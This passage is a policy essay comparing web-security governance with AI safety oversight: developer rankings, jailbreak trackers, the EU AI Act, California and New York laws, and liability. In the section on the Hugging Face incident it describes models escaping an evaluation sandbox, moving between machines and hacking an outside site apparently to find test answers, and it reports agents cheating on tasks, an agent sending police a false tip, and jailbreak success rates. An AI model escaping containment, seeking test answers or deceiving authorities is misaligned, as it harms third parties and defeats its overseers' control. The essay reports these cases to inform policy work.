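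Apple, however, had much less to lose. No CA paid it for access to Safari, whereas a frontier developer may be among a cloud company's biggest customers. Suppliers are often investors too. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic. An investor wants to avoid a disaster that would destroy the company's value, and may get a closer look at its testing than an outsider would. But it also loses money if a release is late. Its incentives are therefore close to the developer's, and a gatekeeper is useful mainly where those incentives don't lead the developer to take enough care.

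Another problem is that Google, Microsoft and Amazon make their own models, so any of them that delayed a competitor's model on safety grounds would face suspicion, even if the delay was justified. Google also trains its models on chips that it designs and runs in its own data centres, so a rule set by other cloud companies would not affect it.

A chip supplier such as Nvidia has fewer ties to any one developer, since it sells to nearly all of them. It has little control over chips after delivery, but developers constantly need new ones, so a threat to withhold the next shipment would put pressure on them. Withholding chips would lose Nvidia sales, and neither it nor a cloud company can tell from the amount of computing a customer uses whether the customer's safety tests were adequate.

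Suppliers could get round that last difficulty by relying on a signed statement from an approved evaluator, much as browsers rely on CAs to check who controls a domain. The supplier's job would then be as simple as Chrome's, but somebody would still have to approve the evaluators and remove the careless ones. Browser makers took years to tighten their rules for CAs, even though who controls a domain is a far narrower question than whether a model is safe. The large cloud providers would probably also have to adopt such a rule together to stop developers moving to the most lenient one, and competition authorities might object to such coordination.

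### The problem of private power

If a few companies can decide which websites, toys or models reach the public, they hold a power that nobody elected them to use. The certificate rules show why this worries people. Certificate authorities voted down a one-year limit on certificate lifetimes, and Apple imposed it six months later. Entrust complained in 2019 that browser makers had written the rule without proving it was needed, and that the customers who would bear the cost opposed it. Google gave the owners of affected sites a little over three months to replace their certificates, with no formal way to object.

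Defenders can point out that the browser makers' rules bind the browser makers too. The P-256 rule affects Google's own CA, Google Trust Services, which now discourages customers from using one of its certificate chains. The forum also publishes its proposals with reasons and records every member's vote by name. The 2025 schedule came in stages, partly so that members could change course if problems appeared. Urgent cases are harder to put to a vote. When a researcher reported that the private keys of eight subordinate CAs belonging to eMudhra had been compromised, Google's security teams acted to protect Chrome and Android users. Weeks of discussion would have helped only whoever had obtained the keys.

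Amazon's rule has few of these protections. Rachel Franz of Fairplay welcomed the removals but told Giella it was unclear how Amazon would approve AI toys in future, and called for a transparent process involving child development experts. J. Paul Wright of Alliance 4 Children, a British group, praised Amazon for "acting where most governments have not" and said governments must catch up.

That division of labour seems reasonable for toys, but it is harder to accept for frontier models, because choosing tests and thresholds means judging which dangers matter and how much delay they justify. Anyone can confirm that a certificate authority (CA) uses a P-256 key, so an unfair decision by Google would be easy to expose. If a cloud company refused to host a model because it found the test results worrying, outsiders would need to see those results to tell caution from self-interest. A private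 rule for frontier developers would therefore need published criteria, and a right of appeal to someone other than the supplier, much more than the browser rules did.

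## Warning labels, public rankings and shaming

Publicity can put pressure on an organisation that no gatekeeper is willing to shut out. On the web, it has mainly come from labels that browsers show to everyone who visits an insecure site, and from lists or grades that let the public compare sites. Researchers have also written privately to the owners of faulty sites. These notices point out problems the owners may not have known about, without embarrassing them or driving away visitors.

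### Chrome's "Not secure" label

Until 2017 Chrome showed a neutral icon beside the address of an HTTP page. Google's *Moving towards a more secure web* (2016) cited studies in which users did not take a missing "secure" icon as a warning. Other research suggested that people stop noticing warnings they see too often, and nearly half of desktop page loads still used HTTP. Google therefore began with the most sensitive pages and extended the label in stages:

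| Date | Pages that Chrome marked "Not secure" |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | HTTP pages that asked for a password or card number |
| October 2017 | Also HTTP pages where the user typed anything, and all HTTP pages in private browsing mode |
| July 2018 | All HTTP pages |

Google then planned to turn the label red when a user typed into an insecure page. It also planned to remove the word "Secure" from HTTPS pages, so that only insecure pages would be marked.

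The first stage has the most direct evidence of an effect. Google's *Next Steps Toward More Connection Security* (2017) reports that the share of desktop page visits going to HTTP pages with password or card forms fell by 23% in about three months. But the web was moving to HTTPS anyway, and Google gave no figure for HTTP pages the label did not yet cover, so it is unclear how much of the fall the label caused.

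Twelve of the hundred most popular sites switched to HTTPS by default in the seven months before Google announced its plan in September 2016, or fewer than two a month. Over the next 17 months the number using HTTPS by default rose from 37 to 81, or about two and a half a month, according to Google's *A secure web is here to stay* (2018). It had reached only 83 by July 2018, when the label covered every HTTP page. Most of these sites therefore switched before Chrome would have labelled all their pages, which suggests that some were responding to the announcement. Free certificates are an unlikely explanation, because companies of that size could afford to buy one. But the pace increased only modestly, and browsers were also withholding features from insecure pages at the time.

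DeBlasio and colleagues acknowledge that users can overlook passive warnings like Chrome's "Not secure" label. The label can still encourage adoption, because a site's owner only has to notice it once. Google's *A milestone for Chrome security* says the label was meant to motivate owners as well as inform visitors. A shopkeeper who sees "Not secure" beside the shop's web address may well fix the problem even if no customer has complained. The label does little for visitors to sites whose owners ignore it, which is one reason Chrome now asks permission before opening such sites.

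### Public grades and lists for websites

SSL Labs, a free service from the security company Qualys, grades the quality of a site's HTTPS. Anyone can enter a domain name, and the service examines the site's certificate and the versions of TLS it accepts, looks for known flaws, and returns a grade from A+ to F, usually within a few minutes. An administrator can see which setting lowered the grade, change it and run the test again. A customer or an auditor can run the same test without the site owner's permission.

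Google has published its HTTPS Transparency Report since February 2016. It has tracked the share of Chrome page loads that use HTTPS and how many of the most popular sites use it by default. Individuals can produce similar statistics because software does the checking. *Top 1 Million Analysis September 2019* (Helme, 2019) presented the ninth scan of the million most popular sites in five years, and Helme published the raw data.

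Even simple measurements like these can change for reasons unrelated to what the sites do. Helme's HTTPS figures fell slightly in September 2019, but the scan had switched to a different list of popular sites, so HTTPS use may not have declined.

Nobody seems to have measured how many site owners adopted HTTPS because of a poor grade or a place on a list. A public grade probably matters more to organisations that people are likely to look up, such as banks, than to the owner of a small hobby site.

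### Private notices to site owners

The evidence on private notices is better, because researchers can choose at random which owners to contact. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale*, used Google's web crawler to find millions of sites with one of four HTTPS faults. They chose faults that browsers did not yet warn about, so that any effect would come from the notice alone. They assigned sites at random to groups of 1,000, emailed the owners in some groups, and checked every site daily for 56 days. The larger of two rounds, in March 2018, included 21,000 sites whose owners were emailed and 8,000 whose owners were not.

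Two-thirds of the emails in that round went through Google Search Console, a free service that owners join to get reports about their sites. The rest came from an address at the University of California, Berkeley, and went to contacts in WHOIS, a public directory of domain owners. The table shows how likely notified sites were to fix their fault, as a multiple of the likelihood for similar sites that received no email.

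| Fault | Email through Google | Email from the university |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated encryption method | 1.40 | 1.56 |
| Outdated version of TLS | 1.48 | No clear effect |
| Incomplete set of certificates | 1.35 | 1.25 |
| Certificate about to expire | No clear effect | No clear effect |

These ratios make the emails look more effective than they were, because few sites fixed the faults without a notice. Only about 10% of notified sites made a repair they would not otherwise have made. The effect of the university's emails is also less certain, because a simpler comparison between groups did not detect it.

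Zeng and colleagues varied the subject line, translated some messages into the owner's language, and compared a version about harm to visitors with a more technical one, but none of these changes made a detectable difference. The sender may matter more than the wording. In a small survey, people who had received the email through Google trusted it more, while one recipient of the university's email suspected a "very sophisticated phishing attempt".

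Results also varied by hosting company. Cloudflare fixed all 30 of the incomplete certificate sets on its servers and Unified Layer fixed 47 of 59, but only about a quarter of those on Amazon's servers were fixed. For three of the four faults, sites among the million most popular were less likely than others to fix the problem. Zeng and colleagues speculate that large organisations change their systems slowly, or that the emails went to the wrong department.

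In an earlier experiment, described in *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues notified thousands of organisations of other kinds of fault, including industrial control systems exposed to the internet. Detailed emails sent directly to the listed contacts worked best, but most recipients did nothing. Those who acted often fixed only part of the problem, and repeating the message did not help.

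Much of the difficulty is getting notices delivered and read. In earlier campaigns that Zeng and colleagues summarise, 6–9% of emails bounced and recipients read 5–15%. Notices seem to work better when the harm is already obvious. In one of those campaigns, 62% of notified owners of hacked websites cleaned them up, compared with 45% of those who weren't notified.

Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, identify two obstacles: reaching the right person and giving that person a reason to act. They tested cutting off the faulty system until its owner repairs it, which deals with both obstacles and gives the sender of the notice control over access.

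These results matter for the many companies that build products on other companies' AI models. Frontier developers are easy to contact, but nobody has a directory of every shop or insurer with a chatbot. A model provider already has a business relationship with each of its deployers and has their email addresses, so it could do what Google did in the experiment. For example, it could tell a deployer that its product seems to be talking to children without a suitable filter, and explain which setting to change. If deployers behave like website owners, most will not act on the email, but sending it would take the provider very little effort.

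### Grading AI developers

The most prominent ranking of AI developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it has published four editions since November 2024. The latest, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and access for outside testers before release;
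- current harms, which includes benchmark scores, user privacy and the handling of serious incidents;
- safety frameworks;
- existential safety, meaning plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities;
- governance and accountability, including protection for whistleblowers;
- information sharing, from publishing a model's standing instructions to taking part in policy debates.

The institute's staff collect evidence from company documents, benchmarks and news reports, and send each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains that match their expertise. The experts include Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averages the reviewers'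 grades in each domain, and averages the six domains. Reviewers grade against fixed standards, so in principle every company could do well.

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
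| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The overall grades hide large differences between domains. Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing but only a D+ for existential safety, where no company did better. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, received a C- for current harms and Meta received a D-, although Meta finished ahead of both overall.

Some of the changes since December are too small to mean much. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. The institute also added a reviewer and two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, after the previous edition. Either addition could easily move a score by a few hundredths, so OpenAI's drop from C+ to C is not good evidence that its practices got worse.

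Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth is easier to explain, because it published a more detailed safety framework and extended its rewards for people who report flaws to cover catastrophic risks. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and found large gaps in its tests. xAI also did not answer the survey, for the first time since the first edition. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and not answering also leaves reviewers with less evidence on the others, so some of xAI's fall may reflect the missing answers rather than weaker practice.

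### Problems with the grades

The main weakness of the Index is that it depends heavily on what companies choose to reveal. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify their claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice, so a company that tests carefully but publishes little could score below one that does less and describes it well. The institute therefore chooses indicators for which meaningful evidence exists, which leaves out some important matters, such as how much companies spend on protecting model weights from theft.

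The grades are also hard to reproduce. Reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator within a domain, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The institute says this freedom lets reviewers use their expertise, but concedes that it conflicts with treating every company consistently. SSL Labs, by contrast, applies the same published rules to every site, so two people who test the same site on the same day should get the same grade.

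Some indicators measure agreement with the institute's own policies. One records whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company could test its models thoroughly and still oppose such a ban.

The Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. That rules out financial ties to the companies, but not strong opinions about them. The institute's website quotes one reviewer, David Krueger, calling the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads a group that advocates AI regulation. Their judgements may be right, but a company can dismiss a bad grade as campaigning more easily than a shop can dismiss an F from SSL Labs.

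An index like this could also be unfair to Chinese companies, which work under a system that relies less on voluntary public documents. To reduce that risk, the institute gives reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation. The reviewers still criticised Chinese developers for leaving existential safety to the government, which they called "complete passivity".

Other ratings are a weaker check on the Index than their number suggests, because the Index draws on some of them. It takes its safety-framework indicators, and some of its evidence, from the nonprofit SaferAI, which publishes its own ratings of the same frameworks. If SaferAI overlooked something, the Index could easily overlook it too. The Index also draws on AI Lab Watch, a site by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that tracks companies' safety work. As of July 2026, Stein-Perlman had not updated the site since September 2025, whereas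 Helme's software could scan a million websites twice a year.

### Whether a grade has changed anything

No developer seems to have said publicly that it changed a safety practice because of a grade. Several have made improvements that earn credit in the Index, including longer and more detailed safety frameworks. But the Future of Life Institute notes that these appeared as legal deadlines approached in the European Union and the United States, and the law is a more likely reason than a grade. Over the same period, several leading developers weakened their pledges to pause development, despite the bad publicity.

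Five of the nine companies answered the survey in 2026, so some care at least a little about how they are graded, but filling in a form is much easier than delaying a model.

Better evidence would come from changes that no law requires. For example, the Index recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews risks. If OpenAI did so soon after the July edition, that would suggest the criticism had some influence, and internal emails or staff testimony could confirm it. Researchers could also study companies newly added to the Index, such as Mistral, which received its first grade in 2026. They could compare its practices before and after the grade with those of a similar developer that the Index leaves out.

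The institute could even run an experiment. Its latest edition makes about 30 recommendations to the nine companies. The institute could publish a randomly chosen half, send the other half privately, and compare how many of each the companies had adopted by the next edition. One edition would be too small to settle much, but the institute publishes two a year and could combine the results.

Criticism of a specific product has a better record. Bad publicity preceded both FoloToy's safety audit and Amazon's removal of AI toys, though law and lost access to a model may also have contributed. Parents could understand at once what was wrong with a teddy bear that discussed sex, and both a retailer and a model provider could act on the complaint. A C+ for a whole company, by contrast, gives a customer little idea of what might go wrong with its product, or what the company should fix first.

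### Testing released models from outside

Some ratings are based on tests of the models rather than on developers' accounts. Gray Swan, a company that tests and sells security for AI systems, runs new models through its own benchmarks and publishes the results. By early December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* contained 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks. For chemical and biological weapons, the tracker gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. Another benchmark measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

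In Gray Swan's November tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave way to 1.4% of attempts on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological weapons, and it cheated in 0.8% of runs. The figures for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7%, 6.2% and 8.0%. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in December that the tracker, apparently Gray Swan's, had found large differences in how leading models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

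Low success rates can still be worrying, because an attacker can try more than once. Gray Swan also runs public competitions. In one held in late November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages trying to break the safeguards of 26 models, and about 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, half the attackers would succeed within 25 messages. But only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded, so skill evidently matters a lot.

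Readers also have to trust trackers like this. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. That makes the scores more meaningful but prevents outsiders from repeating the test. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which gives rivals a reason to question the results when OpenAI's models do well. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy.

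### Why HTTPS is easier to check

A browser can check a site's HTTPS in a fraction of a second without relying on the owner's claims, and anyone else who connects can repeat the check.

Suppose instead that a developer says it tested whether its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and that the model gave little help. To judge that claim, an outsider would need to know:

- whether the testers used a version without safeguards;
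- how hard they tried to draw the ability out of it;
- how many novices took part, and what the comparison group had to work with;
- what result would have stopped the release.

All of this has to come from the developer. Outsiders usually cannot repeat the experiment, because developers rarely release an unprotected version of a model and trials with human volunteers are slow and expensive.

Gray Swan avoids part of the problem by measuring how a released model behaves, which is closer to what a browser does. But this cannot show whether the developer ran its own tests before or after release, what those tests found, or how the company uses unreleased models internally. A model that resists attacks in November may also have been public for the previous month with weaker safeguards.

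Deployers' products are technically easier to test, because anyone can talk to an insurer's chatbot, but testing many of them is hard. Google's crawler could find 1.3 million sites with an outdated version of TLS because the same check works on every server, but a tester has to find out what each chatbot is for before deciding what counts as a bad answer.

Public ratings would be more convincing if they used direct tests wherever possible and kept expert judgement for what outsiders cannot observe, such as testing before release, the use of models inside the company and the treatment of whistleblowers. On these topics, the Future of Life Institute relies largely on what companies publish and on its voluntary survey, which four of the nine developers did not answer.

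## Law, liability, insurance and government purchasing

A government can require developers to answer questions like those in the Future of Life Institute's voluntary survey, and fine companies that refuse. It can also give orders to its own agencies, buy only from suppliers that meet a standard, and decide who pays when something goes wrong. Insurers pay for some of the damage, so they set their own conditions.

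### HTTPS on American government websites

*Policy to Require Secure Connections across Federal Websites and Web Services*, issued by the US government's chief information officer in June 2015 (Scott, 2015), required agencies to serve all their public websites over HTTPS only. New sites had to comply at launch and existing ones by 31 December 2016, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *The HTTPS-Only Standard*. Agencies also had to turn on HTTP Strict Transport Security, a setting that makes a visitor's browser use only HTTPS on later visits.

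The order covered every public page because the White House wanted to stop agencies from deciding case by case which pages were sensitive enough to encrypt. It also covered sites that contractors ran for an agency, so companies that wanted that work had to provide HTTPS.

The memorandum created a public dashboard of agencies' progress but set no penalty. In October 2017, more than nine months after the deadline, the Department of Homeland Security issued a binding directive that gave agencies 120 days to move to HTTPS, which suggests that many had missed the original deadline. The federal requirement probably helped, since most federal sites still used HTTP in 2015. But commercial sites were moving to HTTPS in the same years without any such requirement, so the size of the effect is unclear.

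### Payment rules

Visa and Mastercard now require merchants to use MFA as well as HTTPS. Since March 2025, the card industry's security standard has required MFA for anyone who connects over a network to systems that hold card data. Merchants agree to the standard in their contracts with the banks that handle their card payments, and a bank can charge penalties to a merchant that doesn't comply or stop serving it.

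The EU's revised Payment Services Directive requires banks and payment companies to apply MFA to customers making payments, under the name strong customer authentication. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) concludes that the 2020 requirement has helped to reduce fraud, most clearly for card payments. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require MFA and companies often skip it. Foreign sellers may be riskier for other reasons, so the rule probably explains only part of that gap.

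Total fraud still rose, from €3.4 billion in 2022 to €4.2 billion in 2024, although it stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Some criminals now look for payments that the rules exempt from the check. Others trick customers into approving the payment themselves, which is the main reason customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers in 2024.

The directive generally requires a bank that skips the check to refund its customer, so banks have a good reason to run the check. They have less reason to stop a customer who passes it and then sends money to a thief.

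### Insurers and MFA

Cyber insurers commonly ask applicants whether they use MFA, and may refuse cover to those that do not. An applicant can easily give a wrong answer. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers argued that the manufacturer had claimed to use MFA widely but used it only to protect its firewall. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy.

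It is harder to establish whether requiring MFA lowers losses. Companies that use MFA are often better protected in other ways, so fewer claims among them would not prove that MFA was the cause. An insurer also may not learn how thoroughly a customer used MFA until after an attack.

### Techniques, results and disclosure

A law can require a specific technique, as the federal memorandum required HTTPS. Compliance is then easy to check, but the law becomes a burden if the technique turns out to be wrong. A law can instead require a result and leave the method open, for example by making a bank pay whenever a thief gets into an account. The regulator or court then has to decide whether the organisation achieved the result, often after the damage is done. A disclosure law lets an organisation choose its own methods and standards but requires it to tell the regulator or the public what they are.

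European payment law combines two of these approaches. It specifies the kinds of proof of identity but lets each bank choose the product, and it makes the bank pay for some of the fraud.

By 2015 HTTPS was about twenty years old, and almost everyone accepted it as the right way to protect a web page in transit. AI testing is far less settled. If a legislature required a particular benchmark, developers might soon be running a test that every new model passed, or that models could distinguish from ordinary use.

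### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires all companies that make general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to document them. If a model poses "systemic risk", the company must also evaluate it, including by red-teaming, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, as Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability*.

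The Act does not list the tests. A Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the European Commission in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to writing a safety framework, assessing each model against it and, in most cases, bringing in outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

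The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order changes, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The office can also have a model withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The higher figure applies, so a company with sales of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion.

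The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It does not seem to have fined a model maker yet. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, so it will probably have to concentrate on a few companies.

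The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses, such as assessing job applicants, and these affect many deployers. An amendment in July 2026 delayed most of them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the EU already regulates. It did not delay enforcement against the makers of general-purpose models.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure. Their heaviest duties fall on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). These companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Both laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than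 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with weapons, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Evaluation | Compulsory for models with systemic risk | Company sets its own tests and describes them | Company sets its own tests and describes them |
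| Publication | Mostly documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model | Framework, plus a report with each new model | Framework, plus a report with each new model |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

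New York started with a much stricter law. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required an independent audit every year and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Amendments in March 2026 removed the audit and the ban and cut the penalties by 90%. Legislators in California also weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry (Winshell, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, 2025). Illinois has since passed its own frontier AI law (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

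SB 53's one requirement beyond disclosure is that companies follow their own published frameworks, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty from a company that doesn't. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first to reach the "High" tier for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public.

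Neither state law requires much of an insurer that uses an AI claims assistant, unless the insurer retrains a frontier model so heavily that it counts as a frontier developer itself.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked the model hub Hugging Face. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. The models worked on an isolated network whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software. They exploited an unknown flaw in that service, moved between machines until they found one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI realised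 that its models were responsible.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. KQED explains that the law covers incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials agreed the hack fell below the reporting threshold.

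If OpenAI had filed a report, the public would not have seen it. The text of the law on the California Legislature's site exempts these reports from public records requests, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen. In Europe, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post.

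The hack led OpenAI to ask California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had once opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED soon after the hack that the law was still strong. By September he was saying that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his broader 2024 bill instead of vetoing it.

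On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under much older kinds of law. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) lists the grounds as public nuisance and unfair competition, and reports an allegation that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. If Bonta wins, the order could affect OpenAI far more than a $1 million penalty would.

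Federal AI rules remain mostly voluntary. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had filled in visa forms and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, the White House ordered frontier developers to disclose any similar incidents immediately. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, calls the order the closest the Trump administration had come to a mandate.

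Congress could override state AI laws. A House draft from June would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override them, but it would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Neither had become law by early December.

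### The debate over strict liability

Someone who sues over an accident usually has to prove negligence, meaning the other side failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, proof of harm is enough. Kahn gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places is responsible for anyone the tiger hurts, whatever precautions the owner took.

Suppose a developer could spend $10 million on tests that would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 3% to 1%. The tests would prevent $20 million of expected damage, so they are worth running. Under strict liability, the developer pays for any accident, so it saves money by testing. Under negligence, it pays only if the victims can show that a reasonable company would have run those tests. Because there is no agreed standard for testing and the developer holds most of the evidence, it may expect to win.

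Kierans and colleagues argue that negligence law is stronger than it looks. In a 1932 American case, a court found a tugboat at fault for lacking a working radio receiver, even though most tugs lacked one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. So a developer can't excuse skipping a test by pointing out that its rivals skip it too. Kierans and colleagues add that courts can use voluntary standards, such as the AI risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, to decide what was reasonable.

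Strict liability also works less well when a company is too small to pay for the harm it causes. If the developer in the example is worth only $300 million, it cannot pay more than that, so the tests save it just $6 million on average and it skips them. Requiring it to carry $1 billion of insurance would make testing worthwhile again, because an insurer would need to charge at least $30 million without the tests and $10 million with them. But this works only if the insurer can tell good tests from poor ones and is willing to cover the risk. American law caps the liability of nuclear plant operators at roughly the insurance they can obtain, which leaves the public exposed to any larger disaster.

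Kahn also raises the concern that strict liability could discourage companies from publishing model weights. The developer of an open model cannot monitor or recall the copies, yet it might have to pay for what strangers do with them. Supporters could see this as a strength, since the risk is real and other people already bear it. The effect on small developers and academic researchers would still be severe unless the law exempted them.

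AI companies might also move into their customers' businesses. If a developer has to pay for a deployer's mistakes, it may prefer to build the claims assistant itself and keep the profit.

The case for strict liability is strongest for accidents like the Hugging Face hack, because OpenAI controlled the models and the network and decided to remove the filters, while Hugging Face had no say in any of this. The case is weaker when a deployer or a criminal chose the harmful use, or when the damage is more than any company could pay for.

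Courts may address AI liability before legislators do. Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, includes claims of strict liability as well as negligence, according to PPC Land (2026). The outcome could depend on whether the court treats ChatGPT as a product, which The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* identifies as the most important point in the case. The European Commission abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025.

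### What insurers do about AI

Some insurers have tried to avoid covering harm from AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. A company whose insurer adds such a clause has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes itself or buy separate cover.

A few companies sell that separate cover and attach conditions to it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own testing standard. The audits are similar to an insurer asking for MFA, but an auditor can check a company's use of MFA in an afternoon, while AI agents change with every model update. Insurers also have years of claims from hacked companies to help them set prices, but very few claims from AI accidents, so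 discounts for good testing are partly guesswork for now.

An insurance exclusion can still encourage caution, because a deployer that knows it is uninsured has more reason to test. But victims may not be compensated if the deployer cannot pay.

### Governments as customers

Governments can set conditions for AI suppliers, as the 2015 memorandum did for companies that ran federal websites. In the best-known American example, President Trump ordered agencies in July 2025 to buy only language models that met principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, which have little to do with dangerous capabilities. The same purchasing rules could require evidence that an outside evaluator had tested a model. Developers that sell to the government would probably produce this evidence for their commercial models too, since they could easily reuse a finished report.

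Government purchasing has less influence when the government needs the supplier more than the supplier needs the government. It can also push suppliers to be less cautious, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

### Writing rules for an unsettled practice

The case for disclosure is that nobody yet knows which tests a law should require. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) warns that a government may lock in ineffective rules if it acts early, but may leave the public exposed if it waits. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while officials check their claims and learn enough to write better laws. This approach seems right for evaluation methods, which change every few months.

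California's and New York's disclosure laws are weak on verification. Neither state requires an independent audit, and Ziosi acknowledges that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Without verification, a disclosure law gives the public much the same material that the *AI Safety Index* already uses, although it adds penalties for leaving things out.

Incidents need a different kind of rule, because some are easy to define. Whether a model entered a computer its developer had no permission to use is close to a yes-or-no question, like whether a page uses HTTPS. A law could require a report of every such event, even if it hurt no one or began in a test. New York may be able to do this without new legislation, because its regulator can consider additional reporting requirements when the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. SB 53 gives no similar power to the agency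 that receives California's reports.

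## Practices adopted in name and pledges later weakened

California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow the safety framework it has published, so the law protects people only as well as the framework does. A developer can publish a vague framework, or rewrite a strict one before it becomes inconvenient. Web security has older examples of protections that many organisations adopted without becoming much safer.

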